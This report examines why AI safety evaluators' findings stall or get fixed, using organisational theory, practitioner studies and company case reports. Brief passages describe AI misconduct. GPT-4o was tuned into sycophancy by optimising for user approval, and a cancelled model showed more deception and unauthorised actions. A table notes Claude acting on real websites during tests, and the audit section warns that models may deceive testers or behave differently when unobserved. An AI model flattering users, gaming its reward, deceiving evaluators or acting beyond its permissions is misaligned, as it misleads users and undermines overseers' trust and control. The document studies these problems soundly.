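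The principle is fair to individuals, but applied strictly it can leave no one accountable for a problem. The chest-pain fault at the invented company needed work from several teams, and each could truthfully say that it did not control the result. Gay, Jackson and colleagues (2024) also found evidence in four experiments that superiors and subordinates can disagree about what somebody controlled (*Superior-Subordinate Divergence in Controllability Judgments*). For example, an engineer may feel powerless over a fault while a vice-president thinks the engineer should have escalated it in the first week.

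Robert Simons of Harvard Business School found that companies routinely break the principle that accountability should match control. *Accountability and Control as Catalysts for Strategic Exploration and Exploitation* (Simons, 2010) drew on 102 field studies to compare the resources managers controlled with the results they answered for. The two matched in only a few tasks and functions, where the aim was to get the most from existing operations. In most situations managers answered for more than they controlled, which Simons called the "entrepreneurial gap". According to *Broader Reach, More Innovation* in strategy+business, the gap appeared in 70% of the organisations and was deliberate. One investment bank that wanted new ideas stopped judging its group heads on transaction volume alone and made them responsible for finding business and maximising profit.

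Simons argues against the controllability principle that people who can't reach a target alone will look for help. An evaluator who is accountable for the repair as well as the report has a reason to learn the release schedule, find an engineer with a free week and explain the fault in terms that engineer can use. Some survey evidence is consistent with this argument. Goizueta Business School's *Managers’ performance measures and their work behavior* describes a survey in which Karl Schuhmacher and three colleagues asked 432 managers about the measures their companies used to judge them. Less controllable measures were associated with more stress, but also with more flexible views of the job and more cooperation with peers.

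Colleagues may not be willing to help. Elided Branches' *Entrepreneurial Gap* (2015), a blog post by an engineering manager, argues that the gap works very well when everyone shares the same few goals. When colleagues compete for scarce resources and their bosses grade them on different outcomes, the best political players tend to win. Evaluators are at a disadvantage in that competition because they ask for engineers' time and have little to offer in return.

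The field evidence also concerns ordinary business goals. *How Top Managers Use the Entrepreneurial Gap to Drive Strategic Change* (Simons and Dávila, 2021) followed the German company Henkel from 2008 to 2013, while its leaders deliberately made managers answerable for more than they controlled. Henkel became a top performer in its markets, but it was also carrying out a new strategy, so it is unclear how much the gap between accountability and control contributed.

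#### High demands and little control

In *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, Robert Karasek (1979) used national surveys of working men in Sweden and the United States to study what happens to workers who face heavy demands with little freedom to decide how to meet them. He left women out because housework complicated the relationship between their jobs and their mental health. He sorted jobs by their demands, such as workload and time pressure, and by "decision latitude", which combined the use of skill with authority over one's own work. The combination of high demands and low latitude was associated with mental strain and dissatisfaction.

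Karasek observed that authority should ideally match responsibility, but in the American data the correlation between job demands and decision latitude was only 0.11. Many people therefore had much more of one than of the other. He advised giving workers more say in how they did their jobs, which he thought could reduce strain without lowering output.

Later research supports the link with mental health, though not every part of his theory. Seidler, Freiberg and colleagues (2022), in *Elevated risk of depression and anxiety disorder by „high strain“ occupations*, combined ten studies that followed workers over time and found that the risk of depression was 73% higher in high-strain jobs than in jobs with low demands and high control. But *Psychosocial working conditions and the risk of diagnosed depression*, a Swedish study based on health registers, found evidence that low control predicts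 depression better than high demands do, and little evidence that the two make each other worse. If so, more control would help evaluators more than a lighter workload would.

An evaluator's job doesn't fully fit Karasek's scheme, however, because his questions were about people's control over their own tasks. Safety evaluators may choose their tests, learn new methods and work without supervision, which would count as high latitude, and still have no influence over whether anyone fixes the faults they find. Karasek's results make strain plausible in such a job but don't measure it. They also concern workers' health, and an exhausted evaluation team could still get the faults it finds fixed.

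### Owners, overseers and auditors

The three lines model is a widely used plan for dividing responsibility for risk inside a company. It probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s and became much more popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI companies could use it.

| Role | Duty | Reports to | Safety testing that would fit |
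|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of risk | Build and release the product and manage its risks | Management and the board | Developers' tests during training |
| Overseers | Advise the owners, monitor them and challenge their work | Management and the board | Separate tests before a release |
| Independent auditors | Check the work of both owners and overseers | The board | Reviews of whether tests were sound and teams followed up findings |

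Most evaluation teams look like overseers. They have expertise that product teams lack, challenge those teams' work, and usually report through their own managers to the same chief executive. A team that also builds safeguards, as OpenAI's first framework expected of its preparedness team, is partly an owner and can't independently judge what it has built. Schuett is wary of making technical safety teams overseers because in practice they rarely consider themselves responsible for managing risk. A company that wants them in that role has to tell them so and should probably change their job descriptions.

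Schuett collects several criticisms of the model from banking and elsewhere. The owners of risk often earn more by taking it. Overseers who work close to profit-seekers may adopt their attitudes, or may lack the skill to challenge them. They may also see only what the owners choose to show them, without realising it. An evaluation team that receives a "near-final" model and a list of approved topics from the product team could easily be in this position. Critics also argue that extra layers create false security, since each group can assume that another has dealt with the problem.

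There is little evidence that the model reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it helped companies meet their risk objectives. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. But an audit can lower perceived risk by reassuring people, even if actual risk hasn't changed.

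#### The case for internal audit

Outside directors work part-time and learn about the company mostly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. An internal audit team works inside the company but reports to the board, so it can tell directors whether to believe the executives. Schuett (2024) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies need such a team because their safety evaluations can mislead. Developers may never test for a particular danger, or a model may behave differently outside the laboratory. People who want to release a model may play down worrying results, and a model might eventually learn to deceive its testers. Auditors could examine how the company chose its tests and sit in on discussions of the results. A worried evaluator could also go to them when a research lead insists on releasing a model.

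Schuett acknowledges that audits have limits. They slow releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks an audit that found flawed methods could have added weeks or months. Senior managers also often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. The benefits depend heavily on who the auditors are, and few people know both AI and auditing.

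*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things auditors can study: the model itself, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), or the company's decision process. Conclusions about a model go out of date quickly as people discover new attacks. Decision processes change more slowly, and auditing them interferes less with launches. Gomez and colleagues put the average interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a company that audits once a year will release about three models between audits.

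An audit of the decision process seems to offer the most benefit for the effort when findings stall. An auditor could pick 30 serious findings from the past year, trace what happened to each and tell the board how many ended in a successful retest. Auditors need a lot of access to do this well, and Gomez and colleagues warn that giving them sensitive technical information increases the risk of a leak. The audit team still can't order a repair and can only inform a board that has the power to demand one.

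### Policies that change only the paperwork

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a formal policy but carries on working as before. The policy satisfies regulators, customers or worried employees, while the old routines still get the work done. For example, an AI company might create a release committee that meets the afternoon before each launch, when the advertisements are already running and nobody expects it to object. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, as the committee's members may sincerely believe they are reviewing the release.

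Schuett describes a similar danger without using the term. A pause in development is very expensive, so staff have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate, and may come to treat the safety framework as boxes to tick. He also notes a concern that a company's reputation may depend more on being seen to be audited than on what the audit contains. This concern is about outside audits, but it could apply to internal ones.

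If a policy is decoupled from practice, evaluators will file more reports and hold more meetings, but the product team will release much the same systems on the same dates. The theory's main weakness is that an outsider would have trouble recognising this. A company that never delays a launch may be ignoring its evaluators, or its engineers may be fixing problems early enough that delay is unnecessary, and the committee's minutes could look identical in both cases. Test results from before and after repairs would help to tell the two apart, as would a record of launches that changed because of a finding.

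Decoupling can also be temporary. A company may adopt a rule for show, and its employees may later cite it in arguments. An evaluator who can point to a published safety threshold has a better chance of delaying a release than one who only has an opinion, whatever the company's motives for publishing the threshold.

### Independent or embedded evaluators

The case for independent evaluators is strongest when a problem would take a lot of work to fix. An evaluator on the product team works to its launch date, reports to its manager and probably shares its bonus, so they will be tempted to call such a problem minor or to wait for one more test. Even without such pressure, people who spend every day with a team tend to see its problems as the team does. Independent evaluators can keep their test questions secret, and their manager can take an unwelcome result to the decision-maker without the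 product manager's permission.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside the product team, hear about a risky design before anyone has built it. They know which part of the system caused a failure and which engineer can change it, and they can check a repair the same day. Independent evaluators often arrive late, with a report that the product team has to turn into specific tasks. The product team may also dislike them. Schuett notes that some AI companies seem to have a divide between product and safety teams, which makes trust harder to build. Independence adds little except delay when a fix is easy and nobody opposes it.

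A hypothetical example shows how the prospect of a launch delay can affect the choice between independent and embedded evaluators. Suppose independent evaluators find 60 of every 100 faults and report 95% of those frankly, and the product team fixes half of the reported faults. About 29 faults are fixed. Suppose embedded evaluators find 80 and report 70% of those frankly, and the team fixes 80% of the reported faults. About 45 are fixed. If repairs would delay a launch, and this cut the embedded evaluators' frank reporting to 30% with everything else unchanged, only about 19 faults would be fixed, fewer than with independent evaluators. In reality, the prospect of a delay would also make the product team less willing to act on independent reports, so the advantage of independence depends on whether somebody can make the team act.

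A company can combine arrangements. It can put evaluators in the product team's office, with access to its code and meetings, while a manager outside the team sets their pay and promotion. It can also keep a separate group for the final tests before release. This costs more, and the evaluators in the office may still grow loyal to the product team. But it removes the most obvious conflict of interest, because the product manager no longer writes the evaluators' performance reviews.

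OpenAI reportedly moved preparedness work into existing teams, which would count as embedding in this sense only if those teams also build the models. The reporting line to the head of safety wouldn't be enough to establish how independent the evaluators are, because a product executive could still informally influence budgets and promotions.

### Error budgets

Engineers who run large online services use an error budget to manage a similar conflict. Product developers want to release new features, which sometimes break things, while reliability engineers want the service to stay up. The budget is the amount of failure that both sides will tolerate. If the target is for a service to work 99.9% of the time, it may fail for 0.1% of a 30-day month, or about 43 minutes. Developers may release features until those minutes are used up. Feature releases then stop, and the developers work on reliability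 until the service is back within its budget.

The rule corrects the bias in the $3 million example. Developers who ignore reliability lose the ability to launch, which is what they care about. Reliability engineers can't block a release just because it carries some risk, since the company has already agreed to tolerate some failure. Neither side has to win an argument about severity two weeks before a launch. But managers have to enforce the rule, and if the company grants an exception every month, the rule becomes another decoupled policy.

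Safety harms fit the rule less well, partly because they are harder to count. A monitoring program can detect an outage within seconds, but if a chatbot tells somebody with chest pain to wait until morning, the company may never find out. A team could also stay within a safety budget by looking for fewer problems.

Suppose the invented company tolerates unsafe advice in up to 1% of long conversations. Its retest found 6 failures in 500, or 1.2%, but that result is consistent with a true rate from about 0.6% to 2.6%, so the company can't tell whether it has exceeded its limit. It could narrow the range by sampling many thousands of conversations, if it had a reliable and affordable way to grade them and its users' permission to read them.

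Rare disasters are even harder to manage with an error budget. If each release has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a company has about a 60% chance of making ten releases without one (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and in that case its error budget would look untouched throughout. The first failure could then do damage that no later pause in releases could undo, whereas a service usually recovers from 43 minutes of downtime. Attackers make the problem worse, because a jailbreak discovered on Monday can spread to thousands of users by Tuesday, so a low failure rate last month is weak evidence about the next month.

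An allowance for injuries also raises a moral objection. Lost minutes of service are roughly interchangeable, and a company can compensate customers for them, but few people would accept a rule that lets a product team launch new features because this month's injuries are still below the limit.

An error budget could still work for frequent, less serious faults that a company can measure well, such as refusing to answer harmless health questions. For a fault that might kill someone, the company would do better to halt releases on a credible warning than to wait for enough failures to accumulate.

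## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

Most of what researchers know about evaluators and product teams comes from interviews and surveys. Few of the participants were safety evaluators in the narrow sense. Most worked in responsible AI, an umbrella term for efforts to make AI systems fair, explainable, private and safe. Like safety evaluators, they find faults in systems and then have to persuade another team to change them. Their experience is a reasonable but imperfect guide to what happens to safety findings, because a manager who ignores a complaint about biased shopping recommendations might still take seriously a report that a system gives dangerous medical advice.

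### Common ground across 161 studies

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who do responsible AI work at companies. They searched research databases for papers published between 2018 and August 2025, followed citations until they found no new studies, and sorted the results into themes. Of these studies, 106 used interviews (with an average of 27 participants), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two ran controlled experiments, so although researchers know a lot about what practitioners believe holds them back, they know very little about what would happen if a company removed those obstacles.

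More than 120 of the studies reported that companies rank responsible-AI work below other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams and schedules set by product teams, which left time for only a superficial check. Start-ups had even fewer resources. The count measures how often studies have reported this complaint since 2019, but not how many companies neglect the work, because it gives a study of a dozen dissatisfied people the same weight as a survey of a thousand.

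More than 120 studies found that people doing this work often lacked the expertise for it. For example, some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant. A product manager who distrusts such results may be doubting the quality of the evaluation rather than prioritizing the launch.

Deng and colleagues also found improvement. In studies published before 2023, developers often discovered bias by accident, or began checking for it after a casual conversation. Later studies describe dedicated jobs, regular testing procedures, mandatory checklists and internal audits. At some companies, good documentation of a model's evaluation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. The best evidence of change may be a follow-up study in which the same 26 practitioners, interviewed in 2020 and 2023, reported a broad shift towards treating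 AI ethics as important. But formal review boards remain fairly rare, and those that exist often have no clear power over development.

Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published similar studies to those they reviewed. Their main finding is unflattering to the industry, so bias toward Microsoft probably doesn't explain it. Their account of progress deserves a little more caution.

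### Late tests and outnumbered testers

The red teams that Ren and colleagues studied in China usually started after the product was built, so a serious finding meant expensive rework. Some managers made it clear that they didn't want serious findings. A contract tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the engineers defending the system (the "blue team") win, to avoid a lot of trouble later.

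When testers made the weather-forecasting system produce fake disaster reports, the leaders were at first amused and thought the reports might attract attention on social media. Once they understood how serious the weakness was, they grew furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

The testers were often junior as well. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The difference in numbers needn't be a problem, since it can take more people to repair a system than to break it. The difference in rank is more worrying, because an intern may have to tell a senior engineer that the design is wrong. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of responsible-AI staff, reports that several interviewees thought colleagues had listened to their concerns because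 of their own seniority.

Ethics staff at technology companies told Ali, Christin and colleagues (*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, 2023) that product teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before releasing it. By then, any correction was rushed, if it was possible at all. They had better experiences when teams came to them at the design stage. One thought early contact would remove most of product teams' anger about late objections.

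This is evidence for bringing evaluators closer to the product team. The interviewee who warned Ren and colleagues that closeness to developers makes testers less inventive was a university researcher, so he may not have been describing life inside a company, but their study offers some indirect support for his view. When defenders see a list of planned attacks in advance, they strengthen the system against those attacks, and a manager told one group of testers not to bother with methods already described online because the engineers would have defended against them. Product teams should strengthen their systems against known attacks, but the danger is that everyone then assumes those attacks no longer work and nobody checks.

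Some testers also had little freedom to look for new problems. At a social media company, four people each monitored a different part of a list of forbidden keywords, and their discussions stayed within the list. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant on AI safety, rather than the least. A company that asks its testers to look for so little can fix everything they report and still have a dangerous product.

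### Who product managers think is in charge

The ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues saw product managers as the people with power, because they controlled the time and money that any change would need. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product jobs in several countries. The interviewees, however, generally described themselves as guardrails, who keep to standards others have set, rather than gatekeepers, who decide what is acceptable. They thought those decisions belonged to senior management or specialists.

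Some practitioners had done nothing about responsible AI because they assumed another team was handling it. One said of the many approvals a product needs before release, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." Such trust is reasonable in a large company, where nobody can check everything. But a finding can stall without anyone deciding to ignore it if the evaluators expect the product manager to act and the product manager assumes the specialists or a vice-president already have.

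In the survey, 77% of respondents said that they or their teams struggled with a lack of clarity about what responsible use of generative AI looks like. Fewer named a lack of resources or tools (46%), training (39%) or incentives (37%). These figures need some care because respondents could choose several options and 27% chose "no challenges", so at least 4% must have reported both no challenges and a lack of clarity. Lack of clarity was still by far the most common complaint, and the interviews help explain why. Product managers said they didn't know what to test, how to imagine the harm a feature might do, or what action would count as responsible. They also often built on other companies' models and couldn't find out how those had been trained.

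One interviewee, called Jae in the study, warned that it would be a disaster to stop people from shipping products and not tell them how to move forward. This is a fair criticism of some evaluation teams. A product manager who is told only that a model "gives unsafe advice in long conversations" has a blocked launch and no next step. The finding is much easier to act on if the report also includes the acceptable failure rate, the conversations to retest and the engineers who could help.

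#### What goes with more testing

About 80% of the survey's respondents said they had taken at least one step towards responsible use. The most common step was protecting private data (47%), which one person can do without delaying anything. Only 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing such as red teaming.

Smith and colleagues then examined which working conditions were associated with each of eight steps, allowing for differences in industry and company size. With committed leadership, the odds of a step being taken (the chance that it was taken divided by the chance that it wasn't) were 1.9 to 4.4 times as high, depending on the step. Clear incentives were associated with six of the eight steps, including audits and adversarial testing, but not reliably with protecting data or documenting how a system works. This fits the interviews, in which product managers said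 they could take small precautions on their own but needed the company's support for anything that took a team much time.

The largest figure was an odds ratio of 14.4 between having a policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing. Smith and colleagues say that a policy makes testing 14 times more likely, which slightly overstates the result. If 3% of people without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would mean that about 31% of people with one did, which is roughly ten times the share. The estimate is also imprecise, because only about 43 respondents had done adversarial testing.

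These responses don't show that writing a policy leads companies to set up red teams. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, a company that sets up a red team probably writes a policy at about the same time. Each respondent also reported both the working conditions and the steps taken, so an employee who thinks well of the company might exaggerate both.

### Promotion for shipping, risk for speaking up

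Jae also gave the bluntest description of what companies reward: "I want to get promoted, but I can't because I can't ship this thing." Other product managers described a conflict between shipping products, which a company can measure within months, and preventing harm that might never happen. Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed this problem of hard-to-measure tasks. Survey respondents complained much less about incentives than about unclear expectations. Incentives may matter less, or people may find it easier to say that nobody told them what to do than to admit that they were thinking about a promotion.

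Ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study similarly said that product teams were mostly friendly and agreed that the work was important, but became less helpful when a recommendation threatened a launch date. One ethics worker had been told that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the company's "North Star" metrics, the few numbers by which it judges its success. Until then, he said, quarterly goals would get in the way however much people wanted to do a good job.

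Evaluators often received no reward for their work. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019, and 11 of them were doing responsible-AI work on top of their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model due for release. The newer studies suggest that more of this work is now part of somebody's job, but evaluators who hold these jobs still can't be sure that a good finding will help their careers.

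Reporting a finding can also harm the career of the person who reports it. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to discover a problem near a launch and have to become a whistleblower. He had no protection, and he thought that people who were "not senior enough" were under pressure to tell teams to cancel their products. Another said that calling loudly for more brakes was risky because the process did not allow for it. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for women and people from ethnic minorities, who were often also the most committed to the work. These evaluators had accountability without control, since they could not change a product but expected to suffer if they raised the alarm, and perhaps also if they kept quiet.

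### Getting results without authority

When evaluators can't order a change themselves, they have to persuade someone with the authority to do so. Interviewees describe a fairly consistent set of tactics for this, but nobody has counted how often each one works.

Ethics workers describe relying on allies to get their findings heard. One interviewed by Ali and colleagues would find out which member of a product team had the most influence, then work with the team's manager and an engineer to make sure the right people heard his results. Another depended on engineers' goodwill and had to be careful not to message them too often. An interviewee of Rakova and colleagues took screenshots of an algorithm's worst results and circulated them among important colleagues. These relationships take months to build and can be quickly undone by a reorganisation, and one intern had three bosses in three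 months.

Some evaluators avoid the language of ethics. A researcher who had worked at several companies rarely said "fairness" to engineers and told them she was there to help them make a better product. This approach works best when a fault annoys users, and less well when they like it, as some did when ChatGPT flattered them.

Numbers can help, but a product team can also use the lack of them as a reason to wait. One intern's job was to show that a platform would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before. Engineers who received fairness tools wanted to know whether to aim for a score of 80% or 85%, and the ethics staff often had no answer. Teams that agree on a limit before testing avoid both problems.

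Practitioners also get attention by warning about press coverage and legal action. Some of those interviewed by Rakova and colleagues said they asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it after the public has noticed. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cited current and expected laws to win support, and that this worked particularly well at companies with established legal and compliance departments.

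Customer demand can be even more persuasive, because meeting it brings in money now. In two of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers had asked for it. At the invented company, the evaluators had failed for a week to get the chest-pain fault fixed. A hospital might succeed in a day by refusing to buy the assistant until the fault was fixed.

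Finally, evaluators ask less of product teams by building automated tests that engineers can run as part of their existing work, without giving up much time.

All these tactics favour findings that are easy to justify on business grounds. A fault that could lead to a lawsuit or lose a large customer will find supporters, but even a severe fault may not if the people it hurts are neither customers nor likely to sue. Researchers have also warned that a company persuaded by arguments about profit may do just enough to protect its reputation. Persuasion also often fails. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. This suggests that few auditors get everything they ask for, but not that 80% of recommendations failed, since an auditor with one rejected suggestion out of fifty would count.

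Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how a typical AI company could do better. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have a veto that no other consideration could override, instead of having to rely on persuasion. The participants were already interested in responsible AI, and few of them would have been responsible for explaining a cancelled product to its customers.

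### Letting engineers choose the work

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, tried a less directive way to bring a start-up into line with the EU's AI Act. The company had about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers, its AI governance officer, drew 14 requirements from the Act and invited the engineers to a 90-minute workshop instead of writing instructions for them. Seven developers and a product owner split into three groups, noted what they already did about each requirement, and suggested what else they could do. They then plotted every suggestion by effort and impact. Afterwards the chief technology officer agreed to a 12-month plan, and the first actions went into the same ticket system as the rest of the engineers' work.

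Some requirements matched what the engineers already wanted. The law requires automatic records of what a high-risk system does, and the engineers needed such records to investigate customers' complaints, so one logging tool served both purposes. Other requirements took almost no work. For example, the product already told users that they were dealing with AI, so somebody only had to document it. But the engineers rated technical documentation and formal risk management as a lot of effort for little benefit, because they thought these mainly served auditors.

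The workshop changed how some participants saw governance. One said afterwards that it seemed less like a "necessary evil". But seven of the eight still agreed that it competed with product improvements for time and resources.

An evaluation team could use parts of this method, for instance by filing findings in the engineers' own ticket system and asking them to propose the fix. But it would have a harder job, because nobody at the workshop had to admit to a fault or delay a launch, the company's leaders already supported the effort, and its products were not in the AI Act's high-risk category. The participants also gave their opinions to a colleague who knew who they were. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed the results for only eight weeks, which is too short to show whether the tickets would be dropped in a busy year.

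### Who took part, and who did not

Almost everything in these studies is one side's account of the relationship. An evaluator may say that a product team ignored a serious finding, while the product team may remember a vague report with no evidence. Product managers may also overstate the precautions they take. Researchers could compare the two accounts by following particular findings through a company's records and interviewing everyone involved, but none of these studies did so. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe anyone at work.

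The samples are also small. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 (42%) were volunteers, but even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 61%. The samples were not random, because researchers usually found interviewees through acquaintances and earlier participants, who tend to know people with similar views. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many of those who declined mentioned confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so people with the most serious stories may have been the least free to tell them.

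The survey of product workers drew on a wider group, perhaps too wide. Only about half of the respondents called themselves product managers, a fifth worked in information technology, and using a chatbot at work was enough to qualify. Google paid for the survey, and one of the researchers on the interview study of ethics staff worked at Google Research. Both studies' findings reflect poorly on technology companies, so there is no obvious sign that these connections softened the results.

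Safety evaluators at the companies building the most capable models hardly appear in these studies. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people, of whom five were full-time testers inside technology companies and five were university researchers. Deng and colleagues found that most of the 161 studies concerned older kinds of machine learning, and they named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places researchers should study next. Evaluators there might have an easier time than the ethics staff of 2019, since their employers have published safety thresholds they can cite and regulators are watching. But a new model is due every few months and more money depends on each release, which might make their work harder.

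## Case reports from AI companies

The public knows about evaluators at the leading AI companies mainly through individual cases, most of which became news because something had gone wrong. Most of the detailed cases come from OpenAI. The company has published long accounts of its mistakes, and dozens of its current and former employees have talked to reporters. The cases can show how a finding gets lost or acted on, but not how often either happens or whether OpenAI handles findings worse than its competitors.

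| Case | The finding | Who could fix it | Who decided | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers thought the model felt "off" | The teams that train ChatGPT's models | Nobody named; the head of ChatGPT oversaw the update | Rollback began three days after launch | Launched, then withdrawn |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | More deception and more unauthorised actions | The teams that train the model | Nobody named; the head of safety systems announced it | Stopped before an October launch | Cancelled; successor released 50 days later |
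| Monitoring of tests at OpenAI, 2026 | Too little monitoring of new models | Security and research teams | Top executives | Months | Wider monitoring, after an attack |
| Dismissed researchers at OpenAI, 2026 | New models may be harder to monitor | Model developers across the industry | Research leaders, on the dismissals | Unresolved | Three researchers lost their jobs |
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | Claude acted on real websites | Staff who run the evaluations | Anthropic | About two months to detect and report one action | Live internet access suspended |
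| Meta's risk reviews, 2025 | Any risk in a product update | The product team | Usually an AI system | Almost instant | Fewer reviews by people |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI explained that it makes such updates using reinforcement learning with several "reward signals", which cover whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

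OpenAI's April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also added newer data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

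A new version had to go through several kinds of check before release. OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as blocking, and these mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. Other automated tests measured skills like mathematics and coding, as well as personality. Experts also chatted with the model in informal sessions called "vibe checks". OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work hadn't yet become part of the release process.

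Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and narrowed them to the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. This return rate had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update.

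HH did less well in the vibe check. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it felt off because it tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few experts, and it launched HH. It later called this "the wrong call", but attributed the decision only to "we".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once, and one who asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" got the reply that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to replace HH with the previous version.

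That version, GG, was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Removing HH took about four days, but a clearly less flattering default model, GPT-5, did not arrive until August, more than three months later.

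#### Why the user trial favoured the fault

OpenAI relied partly on users' thumbs-up ratings both to train the update and to evaluate it. A model that had learned to flatter users for approval would score well in both. Adding more users to the trial wouldn't have helped, because the flattery would still have registered as an improvement.

Averages also hide rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial with 10,000 people, that would be seven. If a new version doubled the number to fourteen, the average rating would hardly change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in spring 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases were not limited to the few days when HH was live,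 so we can't use them to measure the harm from that one decision.

#### Had anyone flagged it?

OpenAI and three of its employees give different impressions of how clear the warning was. A week after the launch, OpenAI wrote that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but that it "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, where some experts were more concerned about tone and style. The employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

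Both accounts could be accurate. A team can discuss a fault at length in a chat channel and still write only "feels slightly off" in its test notes. In that case the finding stalled at the first stage, recording, and the people making the decision had a precise number from the user trial but only a vague impression from the testers. The newspaper reported that the channel existed before the launch but gave no date, so it may have opened very late. OpenAI had reason to present the problem as a blind spot, and employees who were worried at the time had reason to remember their warnings as clear. The channel's messages would settle the question.

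Some outside experts were astounded that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, since a researcher had identified the risk in 2021 and Anthropic had built a test in 2022. Such a test might not have changed the decision, but it would have given the testers a measurement of their own, rather than only a feeling, to set against the existing one.

#### The new rule

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, including deception, invented facts and personality. It would do so based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

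The promise gives testers' impressions more weight, but leaves open how much unease should stop a release. Experts will probably find something slightly off in any version with a new tone, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. If it stops only when the experts can prove harm, it will be in the same position as in April. A workable rule would probably specify who must be uneasy and what happens next. For instance, two objections from Model Behavior could trigger a week of targeted tests.

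The pressure to increase usage continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

An earlier case at OpenAI ended differently. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She was concerned about Replika, an artificial companion app that ran on OpenAI's models. Employees argued about the app in memos and on Slack, and some said adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. The outcome may have differed largely because Replika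 was one customer among many, while ChatGPT is OpenAI's main product. Krueger later said that the harm to users had been foreseen.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, the release that OpenAI cancelled

Seventeen months after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's testers again found that a model had attractive improvements but behaved worse, and this time the company didn't release it. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026 as part of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to the Otago Daily Times. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the release.

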